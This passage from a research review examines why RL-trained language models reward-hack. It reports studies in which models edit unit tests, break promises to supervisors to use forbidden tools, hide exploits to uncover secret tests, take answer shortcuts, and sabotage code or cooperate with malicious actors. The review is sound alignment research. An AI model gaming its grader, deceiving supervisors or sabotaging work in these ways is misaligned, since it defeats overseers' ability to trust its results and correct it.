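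*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a different toy model. The less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more diverse its training must be before reward-seeking dominates.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring such pressures in real training. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction is about which motives spread, so it does not support any one of the three causes of an exploit over the others. A direct test would train two copies of a model with equal computation, one on a narrow set of tasks and one on a broad set, and then measure reward-seeking in both.

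The calculation above strengthens the general strategy in every round, but real training can strengthen only what the model actually does, so common habits get more chances to grow. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. A model that acquires good habits early may rarely try reasoning about its grader, much as an agent in an exploration trap rarely tries to work. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motives are ever tested against the reward.

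Reasoning about graders could also become more common without increasing reward. Suppose that half of a model's attempts succeed, and that it mentions the grader in 30 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures. If training doubles the weight of successful attempts, the share that mention the grader rises from 20 to 23 per cent, even if mentioning it has no effect on success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect in a small simulated policy. A trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it accompanied better actions and less common when it accompanied worse ones. Training could not change the trait if no action displayed it. More frequent mentions of graders late in training are therefore weak evidence that such reasoning caused the model's success.

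### Giving a model opposed beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured something closer to a motive. The researchers changed what models believed about their graders and measured how far the models' behaviour changed to match. A model that tries to satisfy its grader acts like one that tries to satisfy its users when the same response would satisfy both, so the researchers had to create cases where it would not.

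Describing the conflict between grader and user in a prompt would not have worked well, because a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated such a description as a test and wrote the code in the user's preferred style. The researchers instead used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model to predict invented memos, news articles and other texts that all treat some claim as true. They produced about 4,600 documents for each claim. The documents described what graders or users preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the models could not just copy an example.

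Most of the claims were about style. Some concerned single and double quotation marks, and others concerned two ways of building a list in Python, an explicit loop and a more compact notation called a list comprehension. None of these options is right or wrong, which makes it easier to see whose preference a model follows.

Early tests that described only one party's preference failed because a model could assume that the party it cared about shared that preference. For example, researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After it learned from documents that EU law favoured comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about users could adopt a grader's favourite style because it assumes users like it too.

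Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on opposed claims:

| What the model tries to do | Copy told that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops | Copy told the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Please the grader | Comprehensions | Loops |
| Please users | Loops | Comprehensions |
| Neither | Usual style | Usual style |

The measure of reward-seeking is how often the first copy uses comprehensions minus how often the second does. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. The logic is the same as in the devaluation tests on rats.

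To check the method, they trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. In the version trained to please the grader, for example, the gap in favour of the grader over users was 81 percentage points for comprehensions. But the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it means a small gap in favour of the grader is not enough to show what a model was trained to do.

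### Four stages of one training run

The researchers then tested four stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, models from later stages sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later models had not just become more responsive to documents in general. Of the four main sets of tasks, two showed a clear increase in siding with the grader and two gave mixed results.

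In a further experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete a coding task. The documents now set honesty against completing the task. This table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
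|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues usually compare odds, because a percentage near 0 or 100 has little room to move. In the early model, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded completing the task. In the late model, they were 68 times as high. A second experiment, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

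The late model's 87 per cent was close to its rate before learning from any documents, so the gap comes mostly from the other copy, which became honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A model like this could pass an honesty test because it expects the test to reward honesty, then lie when it expects something else to be rewarded.

In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership objected to broken promises. It reasoned that the grader would run tests, promised not to use the tool, and then used it. Such reasoning is not always visible. In separate tests for reward-seeking, the o3 models reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic research in which weakening Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and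 lowered its training reward.

The o3 results are good evidence that the late model acted on beliefs about its grader. They do not rule out any of the three causes, because the experiment did not measure whether the model's choices earned the most reward. The beliefs about style were false, so a model that switched to single quotation marks because of them would have earned no extra reward for it.

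This mistake about reward comes from false information, not from a fault like Redish's dopamine surge or from too little exploration. During the original training, the same tendency could have led the model to exploit its grader optimally wherever it understood the grader correctly. To test this, OpenAI would have to run the late model on those training tasks again and compare the reward from its hacks with that from the best honest solutions anyone can find.

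All this evidence of an increase comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Training may affect the two models differently. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before their method worked, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could mean that the method failed. Repeating the test on a version of Olmo deliberately trained to please its grader would help distinguish between these explanations.

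### A habit of skipping tests

Højmark and colleagues use an example to show that a model can hack without seeking reward. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to mark difficult tests to be skipped, so that they never fail. The model might then do this in every project, whether or not anyone was grading it. Training would have rewarded the habit, but the model's actions need not depend on any belief about reward, and the same is true of Turner's trash collector.

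Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by using documents to teach the model that its grader counts a skipped test as a failure, but that its users do not mind skipped tests. A reward-seeking model should then stop skipping tests, while a model with a fixed habit should continue, at least until it receives new training. As with devaluation, the result would not show whether skipping had been optimal in training.

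Højmark and colleagues applied their style test to two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks. The reward depended on unit tests, which check small parts of a program, and both models had learned to edit the files that contained the tests. This table shows the average gap in favour of the grader for comprehensions on short Python tasks, in percentage points:

| Model | Before training to hack | After training to hack |
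|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the hackers' greater response suggests that they had learned something broader than how to edit tests. The evidence for this is much clearer for gpt-oss-120b than for Kimi. Kimi's hacking may have been mostly habit, or Kimi may have responded weakly because the documents described the grader and leadership of OpenAI, which did not make Kimi. Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster.

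Both models' test editing probably began as optimal exploitation, because training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and editing the tests is a reliable way to pass. But the models could have earned the same reward without editing the tests if they had been able to find real solutions.

### Whether hacking was the best policy

The best policy depends on a model's skill. Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 when a program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that editing the tests works 90 per cent of the time and the grader catches the other attempts. A model that can solve 60 per cent of the tasks honestly gets more reward on average by editing the tests, while one that can solve 95 per cent gets more by working honestly.

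If more practice would have raised the first model's success rate from 60 to 95 per cent, its hack was not the best policy it could have learned. In that case, the model was in an exploration trap, because hacking kept it from practising. In the button problem, by contrast, any agent that chooses to work can finish. So showing that a hack beats a model's current honest attempts is weaker evidence of optimal exploitation than showing that it beats every other policy the model could learn.

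In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic and Redwood Research studied hacking in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its production models. They first taught a model about possible hacks through prompts or synthetic documents. Reinforcement learning then taught it to use them, so the hacks must have earned more than its typical attempts. This supports optimal exploitation, and no policy could have earned more than a hack that always received the maximum reward, as in Africa and Ting's proof. An exploration trap remains possible where the hack sometimes failed. Training a copy of the model on recorded honest solutions would help to distinguish these explanations.

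The model also went on to cooperate with malicious actors and attempt sabotage, including in the code for the study itself. This behaviour appeared outside the tasks that the coding reward covered, so optimal exploitation of that reward does not explain it. A general tendency to seek reward could explain some of it, but so could other motives that training strengthened along with the hacks.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiment with open models. Hacking appeared consistently across a range of models and settings, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some tests. Learning to hack is therefore easier to reproduce than any change in motives that might follow.

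Shortcuts can also spread without reducing a model's ordinary performance. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models in four controlled environments learned tricks such as altering an exposed score or behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test. Their normal score sometimes stayed the same or improved. This fits optimal exploitation, since the best policy includes a shortcut that adds reward without reducing it elsewhere, like the one or two useful presses in Metoyer's puzzle. Some shortcuts became harder to remove once learned, which could also be a sign of an exploration trap. Penalizing the shortcut and then removing the penalty, as in the button problem, would help distinguish the two explanations.

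### Models that know they are cheating

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that models had hacked its tasks but said, when asked, that users would not want this. These models had not simply misunderstood the intended objective. But all three causes concern the given reward, and a model that knows what users want could still be right or wrong about what earns reward. Its answer and its hack could also come from different learned habits. To learn more, researchers could give such a model conflicting beliefs about what its grader rewards and what its users want, and see whether its hacking followed its beliefs about the grader.

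METR's 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Højmark and colleagues describe, found more elaborate cheating. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. A reward-seeking model would search for information about the grader, but a model could also have learned a routine for finding tests. OpenAI would have to compare the training rewards of similar attempts with and without the exploits to determine whether cheating earned the most reward in training, because a high cheating rate does not show this.

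### Shortcuts on science problems

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) searched for shortcuts in mathematics, physics and chemistry solutions, where a model had replaced the reasoning a problem was meant to test with guessing, memory or trial and error. In one, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root of the product to estimate their size, then tried nearby primes until the product matched. The match proves the answer correct because a number has only one prime factorisation. Ren and colleagues still count it as a shortcut because they think the problem should test number theory, so the shortcut rates they report depend partly on what they think each problem is meant to test.

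Models took shortcuts in 2.2 per cent of solutions to easy problems, 28.3 per cent for competition problems and 37.4 per cent for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The following rates for individual models combine the two harder groups:

| Model | Correct answers | Solutions with a shortcut | Correct answers reached by a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% |
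| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% |

Three language models voted on whether each solution took a shortcut. On a sample labelled by human experts, they missed 39 per cent of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their measured shortcut rates lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms. But the rates may not be lower bounds for every model. If the same error rates applied everywhere, the judges would overstate any true shortcut rate below about 30 per cent.

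The pattern still fits optimal exploitation of a score that counts only final answers. Only about 7 per cent of GPT-4.1's shortcuts led to a correct answer, but that chance is worth taking if a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one. Weaker models also took shortcuts more often when they could not solve a problem properly, as expected if shortcuts were their best remaining option.

To test whether the models could solve the problems without shortcuts, Ren and colleagues told three of them to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. Under the strictest instructions, shortcuts fell from 22.3 to 6.9 per cent of solutions, accuracy fell from 41.5 to 33.3 per cent, and the models declined 22.5 per cent of the problems. The share of problems they solved both correctly and without a shortcut fell slightly, from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent. So on most of these problems, the models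 had no sound solution to use instead of the shortcut. On competition mathematics, however, one version of the instructions raised this share from 51.9 to 56.2 per cent, so the models had sometimes used a shortcut when they could have solved the problem without one.

None of this shows that shortcuts were optimal in training, because a benchmark's scoring rule may differ from the training reward. Ren and colleagues conjecture that shortcuts were optimal, but did not test this. Shortcuts became less common in successive versions of GPT and Gemini. In Claude Opus, they fell from 50.3 to 20.4 per cent over three versions, then rose to 35.2 per cent in the fourth. The declines do not refute the conjecture, because newer models can solve more problems properly and so gain less from guessing.

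Researchers could test the conjecture by training two copies of a model on the same problems, rewarding one for correct answers and the other only for correct answers with valid derivations. If the conjecture is right, the first copy should take more shortcuts, and those shortcuts should earn it more reward for answers. If a copy trained on worked solutions earned more than the first copy under the answer-only reward, an exploration trap would be the better explanation.

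Researchers could also change the scoring after training to test whether a model guesses because it expects reward. If a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and a blank one scored 0, guessing would raise the expected score only when the answer was more likely right than wrong. Researchers could use documents to teach the model that its grader uses this rule and that users prefer a guess to a blank. The model should then leave more answers blank if it seeks reward, but keep guessing if it guesses out of habit.
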